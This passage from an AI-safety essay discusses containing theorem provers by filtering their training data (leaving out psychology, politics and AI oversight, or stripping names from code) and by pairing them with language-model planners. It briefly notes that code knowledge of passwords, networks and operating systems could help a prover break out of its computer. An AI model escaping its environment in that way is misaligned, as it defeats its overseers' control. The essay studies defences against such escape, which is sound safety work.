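A developer could pretrain a prover on mathematics and science while leaving out text about psychology, politics and AI oversight. AlphaProof, which was pretrained on code and mathematics, is the closest example of what this might achieve, though it also needed problems that Gemini had translated into formal statements. General language models have since overtaken it on research-level problems, and it is unclear how much of their ability they would keep if their training text were filtered this way.

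The prover would be much less isolated. It would learn a human language, and mathematical text contains word problems about wages and elections, as well as forum discussions in which people argue and correct each other. Garrabrant and Kumar note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Filtering would also require the developer to pay for pretraining instead of starting from an existing model.

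Training a prover only on formal proofs and code would remove most ordinary prose from its data. The experiments with GPT-f and PACT suggest that code and formal proofs could still help a good deal, but neither shows how much they would help without general text.

Code contains less about human psychology than prose does, but it still has comments, messages to users and meaningful names. It also shows how passwords, networks and operating systems work, which could be more dangerous than knowledge of people if the prover might try to break out of its computer. A developer could reduce the risk by training on compiled code with the names removed, which would still suit proofs like those about the 123 libraries. But the prover would lose useful hints. Paliwal and colleagues' network did much worse on HOList without variable names.

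In one design, a language model breaks a theorem into lemmas, and an isolated prover tries to prove each one. In BFS-Prover-V2, which Kripner and Straka cite, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner raised the larger model's miniF2F score from 86.1% to 95.1%, cutting the share of unsolved problems by almost two thirds. But BFS-Prover-V2 is itself built on a language model, and an isolated prover might need much smaller steps.

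Cobblestone, a system described in *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines an unreliable planner with reliable checking. A language model drafts possible proofs, and the system uses them to break the problem into parts. It then identifies which parts the drafts prove and keeps working on the rest.

In this design, the prover stays isolated if its training data came from formal sources and it receives only formal goals with neutral names in use. The whole system is not isolated, because the planner was trained on text about people and the world. The main benefit would be that developers could use a weaker, well-tested language model as the planner and leave most of the search to the isolated prover. That benefit would largely disappear if the planner also wrote the specification, because the checker can't detect when a true theorem leaves out what matters for safety.
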